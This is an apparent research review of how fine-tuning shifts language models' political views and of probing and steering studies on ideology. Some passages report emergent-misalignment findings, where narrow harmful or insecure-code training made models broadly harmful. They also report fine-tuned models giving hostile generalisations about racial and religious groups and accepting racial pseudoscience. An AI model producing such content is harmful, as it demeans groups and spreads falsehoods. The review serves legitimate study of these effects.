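Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the answers than examples in a prompt do. To measure it, the team showed the original model five of the training answers, asked it the same questions, and compared the average shifts:

$$A=\bar{\Delta}_{\text{trained}}-\bar{\Delta}_{\text{prompted}}$$

In the main results, training on left-leaning economics shifted answers by an average of +0.17, training on right-leaning economics by −0.19, and training on workplace policy by +0.15. A second round of scoring gave slightly larger shifts for economics. The table shows the averages from that second round over the ten topics.

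| Training answers | Right-coded version | Left-coded version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| Economics, ChatGPT's usual tone | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| Business | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Country or hip-hop | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Classical or popular | −0.03 | +0.16 |

Answers to questions about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed after the economics training, so the scores reflect more than a shift in the model's style.

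GPT-4.1 was both the trained model and the judge, but two tests without a judge showed the same pattern. In 159 forced choices, the model trained on left-leaning economics picked the left-coded option 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the balanced model and 23% for the right-leaning one. On OpinionQA, the original model's similarity to Democrats exceeded its similarity to Republicans by 0.047. This gap was 0.072 after training on left-leaning economics and 0.008 after training on right-leaning economics.

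Training on the balanced answers also shifted the model, by −0.05. The answers' academic style seems a likelier cause than their content, because the shift nearly disappeared (−0.015) when Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat rewrote them in ChatGPT's tone and kept the content. The researchers themselves suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing implications. The balanced training may also have removed some of the model's existing lean, since its score on new economics questions fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale.

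### What economic values can explain

The left-leaning economics answers favour equality, and the right-leaning ones favour efficiency and limited government. A model that learned to put equality first could well move left on health and education, as this one did. The workplace answers express a similar concern for disadvantaged people, and training on 50 of them produced nearly 90% of the shift that the left-leaning economics answers produced. Both results could come from the model learning one value or from it imitating one progressive speaker.

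The right-leaning economics model's shifts are harder to explain by values. Its largest shift was on criminal justice, at −0.32. Someone who distrusts government intervention has no obvious reason to take a more conservative view of crime, and might even want to limit the power of police and prisons. But American conservatives often combine free-market economics with a tough approach to crime, so the model may have picked up their whole set of positions. Its answers also shifted on everyday matters such as holidays and food, which have little to do with limited government. Those scores are less reliable because the judge had to decide what counts as right-wing on such topics.

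### Country music and gun control

Musical taste is a better test, because a preference for country music isn't a political value. Training GPT-4.1 on a country fan's 100 short answers about songs moved it slightly further right than training it on 200 arguments for free markets. Its OpinionQA difference fell to −0.058, which made it closer to Republicans than to Democrats. It was more Republican than the economics-trained model on Pew's 2020 questions about guns (−0.23 compared with −0.03) and even on economic inequality (−0.06 compared with 0.00).

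This is the strongest evidence in the study against the value explanation. It isn't conclusive, because some of the music answers contain moral language. The country fan, for example, wants children to hear songs without "filthy" lyrics, which suggests a concern for purity. But when Yuan and colleagues told other models to value purity, the models' positions hardly moved on the economic axis, so purity probably doesn't explain the shift on inequality.

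The demographic explanation fits better here. The researchers designed the country fan as a conservative, working-class American, and GPT-4.1 may have given the usual opinions of that group. It could also have inferred a character from the fan's blunt manner and attachment to older songs. The answers convey both group traits and personality, so the result can't show which mattered.

The classical-music snob is more useful for telling whether the model learned a character or a simple link between classical music and the political right. Its average shift was −0.03, but topics moved in both directions. The model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and cultural taste (−0.08), and left on the environment (+0.08) and non-Western politics (+0.10). A simple link should have moved every topic to the right. The team suggests that the model had taken on the outlook of a snobbish music professor,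 whose politics are not consistently left or right.

The professor is a plausible character, but the researchers proposed him after seeing the results. They also say he leaned left on relationships, although that topic had the largest rightward shift in their own scores.

### The same content in another voice

Rewriting the economics training answers in ChatGPT's usual tone reduced the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning models' free-text answers by about a quarter. Tone shouldn't matter if the models learned only the values in the training answers. The character explanation easily accounts for the effect, because a reply that sounds like the ordinary assistant is evidence that the ordinary assistant is still the one replying.

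Tone mattered much less in the forced choices, where the gap fell only from 61 to 56 percentage points. On OpinionQA, the gap didn't shrink. The judge may have been reacting partly to the academic style of the free-text answers, but the content probably caused most of the political spread.

In a separate experiment, tone had a large effect without any false or political content. The team rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on them, GPT-4.1 became more credulous about health, by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about subjects as remote as architecture. Its score also rose by 0.27 on questions about hobbies, which suggests that the judge again counted some of the style as credulity.

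The format of the training data matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied how training on narrow harmful material makes a model harmful in general. Web documents about villains and domination did not reliably have this effect, but questions and answers based on the same content did. A villainous reply in the assistant's place gives the model much more evidence about the assistant's character than a story about a villain does. The result supports the character explanation and means fine-tuning studies that use different formats aren't directly comparable.

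### Five examples in the prompt

A model that can infer a speaker's values or character from 200 answers might also be able to do so from five. The prompt even instructed GPT-4.1 to keep the same perspective and values "across all topics — not just economics". The table shows the average shifts, with the ten other topics weighted equally.

| | Prompted, economics | Trained, economics | Prompted, other topics | Trained, other topics |
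|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning examples | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Right-leaning examples | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

Five left-leaning economics examples in the prompt produced about three quarters as much spread to other subjects as training did. Five right-leaning ones changed the economics answers almost as much as training did but hardly affected answers on other subjects, and those on criminal justice moved 0.11 to the left. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat describe prompting as an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. That holds for left-leaning economics but not for right-leaning.

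The assistant already leans left, so making it consistently left-wing may take less evidence than making it consistently right-wing. This would fit the persona selection formula, in which an unlikely character needs more supporting examples. However, the model could have learned the economic content from the prompt and kept its default positions on other subjects, and fine-tuning may then have weakened those defaults.

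Other material in a prompt can have wider effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), models read political texts before answering survey questions. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their answers even after the researchers masked the information relevant to the question. Five examples may therefore be too few to show the effects prompting can have.

Graham's team also told the model directly that it was a free-market economist. This strongly changed its tone, but changed its ideology less coherently. The model may have been playing the role accurately, since an economist who favours free markets needn't be conservative about crime.

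### Turning right at the fork

The clearest sign of word association came from 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose right over left 44.5% of the time. Versions trained on right-leaning economics chose right 47–49% of the time, and versions trained on left-leaning economics chose it 36–38% of the time. The right-leaning versions also preferred clockwise to anticlockwise and starboard to port more often than the original model did. Choices between east and west didn't change.

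Neither a belief in free markets nor a conservative personality gives a model a reason to turn right rather than left. The published answer on taxation doesn't contain the word "right", so the model probably recognised the politics of its training data and then linked the political label to the direction. The effect extended to "starboard", so the link must involve the meaning of "right" and not just the word.

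But the effect is small. The two kinds of model differed by about 10 percentage points in their choices between left and right turns, compared with 61 in their political choices. The researchers think the effect may be shallow. Word association evidently happens, but this test doesn't show that it causes the political shifts.

### Extreme answers and lost caution

Some of the trained models also gave extreme answers to eight open questions about particular groups or topics. The original model gave none, but the country fan's model gave extreme answers 51% of the time and the right-leaning economics model 28%, including hostile generalisations about racial and religious groups. Rewriting the economics answers in ChatGPT's tone cut the economics model's rate to 2%.

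An argument about capital taxes doesn't imply hostility to an ethnic group, so the value explanation fits these answers poorly. The model trained on economics accepted racial pseudoscience when a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. That combination sounds like a particular kind of speaker, which seems to support the demographic explanation, as does the effect of the assistant's tone.

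On leading questions meant to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28, and the balanced model also reached 0.28. On questions meant to draw out hard-left views, the right-leaning model's score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, and the balanced model reached 0.22. Right-wing ideology alone doesn't explain why the balanced model matched the right-leaning one on hard-right questions, or why the right-leaning one became more extreme on hard-left questions. Fine-tuning probably also weakened the models' general caution, making them more willing to go along with whatever the question suggested.

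### A smaller model and ordinary data

The same training shifted Gemma 3 12B less, by −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. Balanced economics moved Gemma further right (−0.06) and plain food-safety advice moved it nearly as far (−0.03), so the rightward shift is not good evidence of ideological spread. The forced-choice results were clearer. Gemma picked the left-coded option 39% of the time before this training, 32% after balanced economics, 21% after right-leaning economics and 12% after the country fan's answers.

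The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on the economics answers mixed with an equal number of ordinary answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift (+0.10) and still differed significantly from the original on all ten topics. The right-leaning model kept almost none of its shift (−0.02) and differed significantly only on the environment and on science and technology. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean.

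Ordinary programming help doesn't contradict free-market values, so the value explanation doesn't clearly explain why the shift would shrink. The character explanation can, because each ordinary reply is evidence that the model is playing the usual Assistant. A simpler explanation is that training on the ordinary examples moved the model's parameters back towards their original settings, regardless of what the economics answers had taught it.

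*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) distinguishes two similar accounts of why narrow training makes models broadly harmful. The inference account resembles the persona selection model, in which bad answers are evidence about their author. In the accumulation account, parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

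Nadaf trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and others on the same code presented as teaching material. The first training step pushed the model harder towards harmful answers without the educational framing, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the overall push, and it did not carry over into the trained models' behaviour. Models trained with the educational framing gave harmful answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, and the others 1.8–5.2%.

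Another of Nadaf's results fits better with the idea that the model infers a speaker. Training on a fixed amount of bad advice did more general harm when the advice covered four subjects than the separate effects of those subjects could explain. A political equivalent would replace 200 answers about economics with 200 about economics, music and work, all from the same conservative speaker. If the model infers a speaker, the effect of the mixed set should spread further to new topics.

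### Southern and coastal sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used training data with even less political content. One version of Qwen2.5-32B learned to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another learned to name teams from coastal states. Each learned from just under a hundred examples, all with the same question and only a team's name as the answer. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

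Both models' political answers changed, but not in those directions. Terry asked nine questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9, and the two models usually gave similar answers. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. They often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, while the original model had chosen 5.

The result counts against the simplest versions of two explanations. If either a regional cue or a chain of word associations from Clemson football to the South to conservatism were enough to make a model adopt the region's usual politics, the Southern model should have moved right. But the country fan's answers had moved GPT-4.1 in the expected direction, so the two studies need reconciling.

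One difference is that the country fan's answers reveal more about the speaker. They give reasons in a recognisable voice, while the sports answers only name teams. The sports answers also don't describe a believable supporter, because they name 98 different favourite teams. The model may have learned to name a team from the right region without learning anything about who would support it.

Terry's models were also less coherent. When asked to explain a rating, they sometimes contradicted it, corrected it to another number or produced nonsense. One model rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and then called marriage equality a basic human right. GPT-4.1 remained within one percentage point of its original score on a mathematics test after all the political training. Terry's training may have changed the parameters too much, since its learning rate, which controls the size of each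 change, was 20 times the one Graham's team used for Gemma. This comparison is rough because other settings also differed.

Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions. The original Qwen usually denied having any, and every training example stated a preference without hesitation. A version trained on favourite colours would test this, but the study had no such control. Nine questions are also too few to detect a modest partisan shift in answers this noisy.

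The character explanation can fit the sports result if we assume that the data never described a coherent person, but it couldn't have predicted that result. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a character will be after fine-tuning.

### A country fan who puts equality first

None of these datasets allows a test of cases where the speaker's culture and values conflict politically, because the two either align or one of them is missing.

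The closest existing work uses prompts instead of training. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used constructed conversations to test what models infer about users who state their gender or race but have interests stereotypical of another group. Stating an identity reduced the stereotype's influence but did not always remove it. A predictor trained on the internal activity of one model, Gemma, chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some users, including white and non-binary users. The study did not test how the models answer political questions.

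A fine-tuning version could use four sets of answers about music. The speaker would like either country or hip-hop, and would put either equality or authority first. Asked who should choose the songs on a family drive, the egalitarian would give everyone an equal turn, including the youngest child, and the authoritarian would leave it to the parents. No answer would mention a policy, party or region. The explanations make different predictions about a country fan who puts equality first:

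| | Taxes on the rich | Gun control | Ferry berths, by lottery or auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value explanation | Moves left | Little change | Chooses the lottery |
| Demographic explanation | Moves right, with most country fans | Moves right | No clear prediction |
| Character explanation, if the type is an economic populist | Moves left | Moves right | Probably chooses the lottery |
| Word association | Depends on which words have the stronger political link | Depends on the same words | Depends on how the question is worded |

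The researchers would have to choose the populist in advance, ideally from a survey of real country fans who rate equality highly. Training on country music moved GPT-4.1 by −0.22, and training on workplace policy moved it by +0.15. If similar effects added up, the new model would move by −0.07 on every topic. A populist who moved +0.15 on economic issues and −0.29 on an equal number of cultural ones would have the same average, so the researchers would also have to report each topic separately.

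Another set of training answers could test word association by attributing the same remarks to someone else. The assistant would say that a neighbour loves country music and gives every child an equal turn. If loose associations between words cause the spread, training on these answers should affect the model's politics almost as much as training on the first-person version, but the effect should be much weaker if the model has to adopt the value or the character.

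The experiment would need several training runs for each set, a control with politically neutral answers about music, and a judge other than the trained model. It would also need a check that the model had learned the value at all, for example by asking it how to divide a cake or choose a film. Those questions are not in the training data and have no usual party line. If the model doesn't apply equality to them, its answers about taxes wouldn't be evidence against the value explanation.

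## What the network represents about identity, ideology and preference

Fine-tuning experiments show that training on one subject can change a model's answers on another, but they don't show what connects the two subjects inside the model. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for the connection directly. They record the network's internal activity while it processes a prompt, then change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

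### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per word in each. The layers also contain attention heads, small components that bring in information from earlier words.

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher gives the model many texts with known labels, such as tweets by Democrats and Republicans, and records the activations $x$ for each text. The next step is to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict the label:

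$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

The researcher then checks the predictions on texts not used in the fitting. Moving the activations along the direction defined by the weights raises the predicted score.

Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of this direction to the activations while the model is writing, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it. If $w$ has length 1, the two operations are

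$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha w, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, so it doesn't need a direction. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that are identical except that one is about a Democrat and the other is about a Republican. They then rerun the Democratic prompt, replacing some of its activations with those from the Republican run. If the answer becomes more Republican, the replaced activations carried information that affects the answer.

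A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked three models to spell the names of members of the US Congress backwards. A politician's ideology is irrelevant to this task, yet probes could predict it from the activations, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 for the best attention head in each model. When the prompt asked for a political statement by the same politician, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.88. A model could likewise represent the usual politics of rural nurses without using that information when it answers as a rural nurse.

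Steering shows that a direction can affect the answer, but a large change may push the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. So the direction might still have little effect in normal use.

### An internal map of 169 groups

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested separately whether a model contains information about demographic groups, whether that information is accurate, and whether it affects the model's answers. The main model was Mistral-7B, a small base model from 2023. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat.

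Robbani first measured how much every two groups differed in their real answers to Pew questions, using the Wasserstein distance. The model then read short descriptions of the groups, without any survey question, and Robbani measured how far apart the groups' activations were. If the internal arrangement is accurate, groups that give similar answers should have similar activations. For groups $i$ and $j$ of the same kind, the fit is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

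$$\rho = \text{Spearman}\left(D^{\text{survey}}_{ij},\, D^{\text{model}}_{ij}\right)$$

Robbani calculated this at 1,089 places in the network, 1,024 of them attention heads. Some heads would match the survey by chance, so Robbani chose the best head on one part of the data and scored it on another. The table gives the range from two ways of doing this. It also gives the result for one head that did well throughout, after allowing for similarity between the groups' names.

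| Attributes | Groups | Best head | One fixed head, allowing for wording | Effect of swapping identity, as % of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.37 | 9.2 |
| Race and religion | 30 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.23 | 1.2 |

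The map is less demographic than it looks, because 106 of its 169 groups are defined at least partly by party or ideology. A model can place young Democrats near older Democrats without linking age to any opinion.

For the other 63 groups, the fixed head's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35 once Robbani controlled for similarity in the groups' names. Levels of education and income have names with an obvious order, so the similarity of the words already reproduces part of the survey pattern. For race and religion, the remaining correlation was 0.23, which could be due to chance. A second model, Qwen3-8B, also had its weakest map for race and religion.

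### Swapping the identity in the prompt

Robbani then had Mistral-7B answer survey questions as a member of one group, and replaced the whole identity with another. On average, this moved the model's predictions only 0.004 closer to the second group's real answers, less than 2% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping the persona moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

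The effect looks especially small when compared with the total error, because most of that error is unrelated to group differences. For age and party, the model's answers had an error of 0.300, while a forecast that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question had an error of 0.133. A model could misjudge how everyone answers a question and still get the differences between groups right.

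Mistral-7B got those differences wrong as well. When Robbani ranked the groups by their predicted answers to each question, the correlation with the real ranking was 0.06 to 0.11. Even with sampling error in the survey, a correlation above 0.8 was possible. A probe on the fixed head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did, but it had mainly picked up information about the questions and was no better at ranking the groups.

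The last column of the table comes from a different set of questions, on which the average effect was 3.2%. It was 3.9% in an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B. In both versions, the effect was largest for race and ideology.

Patching supported the same conclusion. Robbani copied the activations of all 32 heads in layer 11 from one identity to another. After correction for multiple tests, this reliably moved the answers towards the new group only for race and ideology, where it recovered 42% of the effect of changing the whole prompt. Patching any single layer had no reliable effect for age and party or for education and income, which had the most accurate maps. Patching only the fixed head never helped, and for race and religion it moved answers away from the new group's real answers.

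Mistral-7B may still use its map despite these results. If several layers carry the same information, replacing it in one layer may change little. The map also becomes less accurate when the prompt includes a survey question, with the correlation for education and income falling from 0.67 to 0.10, so the model may not have an accurate map when it answers. Robbani found that accuracy still didn't predict use when it was measured with the question included, but that comparison covered only six kinds of group.

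The demographic explanation requires a model to use demographic traits, but in Robbani's tests of Mistral-7B, those traits had little effect unless the description also named an ideology. Larger and newer models may differ, since the two that Suchecki and Florès tested responded strongly to social facts such as income. Robbani's results also may not apply to written answers, because they come from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters.

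### A direction from left to right

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for ideology in three small models, including Llama 2. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They then trained a probe on each attention head to predict the politician's score on a left–right scale based on voting records.

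The best attention head in each model reached a correlation of about 0.85, and more flexible probes did little or no better. Kim and colleagues trained the probes only on politicians, but the probes also predicted the political slant of news outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama 2. Steering the models along the directions the probes found moved their essays to the left or right.

Much of that 0.85 could come from party alone. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, and the probe identifies every politician's party correctly. If $r$ is the rank correlation within each party, the overall correlation is

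$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A probe that put each party's members in random order would still score 0.75, which is close to the best result from the name-reversal task. A score of 0.85 implies that $r$ is about 0.4. So the direction mainly separates the parties, but it also contains some information about who is more moderate or extreme.

The information extends beyond American parties. Nourji also trained probes on members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, who came from 15 countries and many parties. The predictions were weaker, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.67, but the heads that predicted best for Congress also tended to predict best for the European Parliament. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92. The same heads could still represent members of the two legislatures along different directions.

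### Label or value

A left–right direction could represent a value, such as equality, or only the label of a political side, along with everything the model associates with that side.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) provides evidence that the direction works largely as a label. Tam trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, a probe ranked them correctly 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time.

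The two percentages come from different tasks, and comparing two tweets is easier than labelling one. The average probe scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The probe is still much more accurate than the model's own answers, but it had the advantage of being trained on labelled tweets.

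Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 political sentences. Asked to finish a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15, the model described benefits for workers when steered left and costs for families when steered right. The leftward version cited the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, and the rightward one cited the libertarian Cato Institute. Other completions included invented quotations from real politicians.

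Caring about equality is a reason to support a higher minimum wage, but not to cite a particular think tank. The steering seems to have introduced the traits of a political camp, including its spokespeople and style. The training data made this likely, because politicians' tweets differ in whom they quote, their style and the values they express.

The direction was imprecise even as a label. When steered toward the political right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, but now cited medical associations. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either, as the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later layers.

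Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered models along directions that predict the voting scores of members of Congress, to test whether the effect carries over to detecting political bias, simulating voting preferences and rewriting biased text. It carried over well to detecting bias but less well to simulating votes. If the directions represented the values behind political choices, steering should have affected the simulated votes at least as much as bias detection. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures.

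*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of opposing statements to learn a separate direction for each of several political dimensions, instead of a single scale. This would let researchers distinguish economic from social positions. However, an economic direction is not the same as a direction for a value such as equality, because it could combine views on taxes, trade and unions just because the same people usually hold them.

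### Neurons for politics in general

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* looks for political stance in individual neurons, each of which produces a single activation. The researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, such as crime, race and the economy. For each topic, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions.

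The researchers call a neuron general if it passed the threshold for all six topics. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. These figures add up to 5% because the researchers set the threshold at 5%. Their ratio is more informative, because it means about 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five.

Copying the general neurons' activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly affected answers on their own topic.

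The researchers also froze the general neurons during right-leaning training, so that training couldn't change them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread to other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale where stances run from −1 to 1. That is a drop of 0.21 points, or a third of the original spread, though the researchers describe it as a reduction of about 20%. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the spread. The general neurons therefore contribute to the spread, but two thirds of it remained with them frozen.

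This method would miss a value that matters for only some topics. A neuron that responds to equality might matter for the economy, race and gender but not for crime, and the formula would then classify it as specific to each of the first three topics. Only neurons that distinguish left from right on every topic, as a party label does, count as general. The researchers could look for values among the neurons that matter for some combinations of topics but not others.

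### Ideological depth

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) proposes a different measure, ideological depth. It combines how reliably a model follows instructions to take a political position with how many distinct political features its activations contain. In the June 2026 revision, Kabir compares Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B.

Kabir counted features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Gemma activated an average of 7.3 times as many features as Llama on 126 political statements. Gemma was also easier to steer. Changing the activations in one layer moved its probability of a liberal answer between 45% and nearly 100%, while Llama's moved only between 80% and 96%. Llama often refused to answer when steered to the right.

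Kabir argues that such refusals can come from a lack of political features rather than from safety training. To test this, Kabir disabled the 71 most politically relevant features in Gemma, and its refusals rose sharply. This is suggestive, but the altered model also sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the change may have impaired more than its handling of politics. Disabling 71 unrelated features would show how much of the effect was specific to politics. The feature counts are also uncertain because they depend on the autoencoders, and a feature that is active on a political statement may not be about politics.

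Kabir's measure doesn't distinguish a model that applies values from one that has a detailed collection of party positions, since either could have many political features. The models' responses do count against a single left–right scale, because the strongest dimension accounted for only about 40% of the variation, even though the statements all came from a test of liberal views.

### A direction for preference

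Gilg and colleagues studied models' task preferences rather than their political positions. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let each model choose which to do. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

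They trained this probe on the default assistant and then applied it to Gemma playing six other characters. One was an evil character who enjoys cruelty and dislikes constructive tasks. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have had about the same correlation with them. The actual correlation was 0.243, which is positive but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. For every pairing of the seven characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity of their preferences could explain.

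Steering had a much larger effect. The team added the assistant's preference direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Averaged over six characters, this could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. Even the evil character chose a harmless task when steered towards it, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

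The team also tested whether all the characters share a single underlying set of preferences. If they did, every probe's predictions should lean towards that set, whichever character supplied the training data. The default assistant's preferences were the obvious candidate. After allowing for the preferences of the two characters involved, the predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The assistant's came second, with those of two other characters about as close. The predictions leaned much more towards the preferences of the character each probe was trained on. A hidden shared set could still exist, but the team found no sign of one in this test.

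For the political part of the work, the team turned survey questions into first-person statements with a clear partisan side. They placed these in the model's own reply and read the preference score while the model played either a Democrat or a Republican. In Qwen, the difference in score between left-wing and right-wing statements changed sign when the character changed. In Gemma, the difference was large for the Democrat and very small for the Republican.

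The clear political reversal in Qwen suggests that the direction tracks what the current character would endorse, but steering along the direction didn't control Qwen's choices. Steering did control choices in Gemma, though the political result there was lopsided. The prompts also mixed party with values. The Democrat, for example, was described as "a progressive Democrat who holds strong liberal values" and as believing in social justice, so either the party or the values could have reversed the scores.

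The direction may represent something broader than preference, such as whether a statement or task suits the current speaker. True statements also scored higher on it than false ones, and in Gemma the order reversed when the model played a compulsive liar.

### Shared machinery and different content

These results weaken the contrast between values and characters. Suppose that $x(o,k)$ is the network's activity when it considers option $o$ as character $k$. The preference for that option could then be

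$$u_k(o) = w \cdot x(o,k)$$

The direction $w$ is the same for every character, but the network activity it is applied to differs. The same direction could rank a sabotage plan above a birthday poem for the evil character and below it for the assistant, because the network represents the two tasks differently for each character.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) hints at how a persona might change a model's internal activity. It compares how models represent 10,000 common English words when playing a liberal and when playing a conservative. The personas changed how the words related to one another, and relations that fitted the persona appeared after about half of the layers. A word such as "tax" could therefore be closer to "fairness" for one persona and closer to "burden" for the other before the model chooses an answer.

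In this picture, the shared direction turns an evaluation into a choice but doesn't contain the standard behind the evaluation, so it is not a value like equality or respect for authority. The character provides the standards, which could be organised by values, by a party's positions or one issue at a time. Evidence for a shared direction therefore favours neither the value explanation nor the character explanation.

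This sharing did not extend to a sadistic character that the team created by fine-tuning Qwen instead of prompting it. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's preferences. Probes did transfer for eleven milder fine-tuned characters in a small Llama model. Training can apparently produce preferences that use different mechanisms. The default assistant is also a product of training, so characters assigned by a prompt may be a poor guide to it.

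### How to recognise a value inside a model

None of these studies isolates a value such as equality. To do so, researchers would need to find a direction in the network that changes the model's answers as valuing equality more would, and the changes would have to differ from those caused by shifting the model to the political left.

They could find the direction with choices that have no party line, such as dividing a cake, sharing office space or taking turns in a game. The people in the examples should vary in politics, job and manner of speaking, so that the probe can't learn a type of speaker instead. Steering along the direction should then have these effects:

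| Issue | Steering towards equality | Steering left |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on the rich | More support | More support |
| A larger deduction for state and local taxes, mostly benefiting high earners | Less support | Probably more support |
| Ferry berths, by lottery or auction | Chooses the lottery | No clear prediction |
| Gun control | Little change | More support |

The issues in the first row, taxes and welfare, can't distinguish the two directions, so researchers would learn little by asking only about them. They should also record how relevant equality is to each issue before they see any answers.

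Measuring the angle between the two directions would be a poor substitute for this comparison, because directions that look unrelated can have overlapping functions. In Gemma, the seven characters' preference probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet they predicted the other characters' preferences fairly well.

Steering would show only that the equality direction can change political answers. The researchers could test whether the default assistant uses it by removing the direction and asking the same questions without any persona. If equality contributes to the assistant's leaning, its support for higher taxes should fall while its answers on gun control stay the same. Removing a random direction of the same size should leave both sets of answers unchanged.

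Researchers could then repeat the test with a Republican character. If steering towards equality also makes the Republican favour the lottery and higher taxes, the value works across characters. If steering affects only left-wing characters, the supposed value is part of a character. If it also makes the Republican take the Democratic position on guns, the supposed value is a label for a political side.
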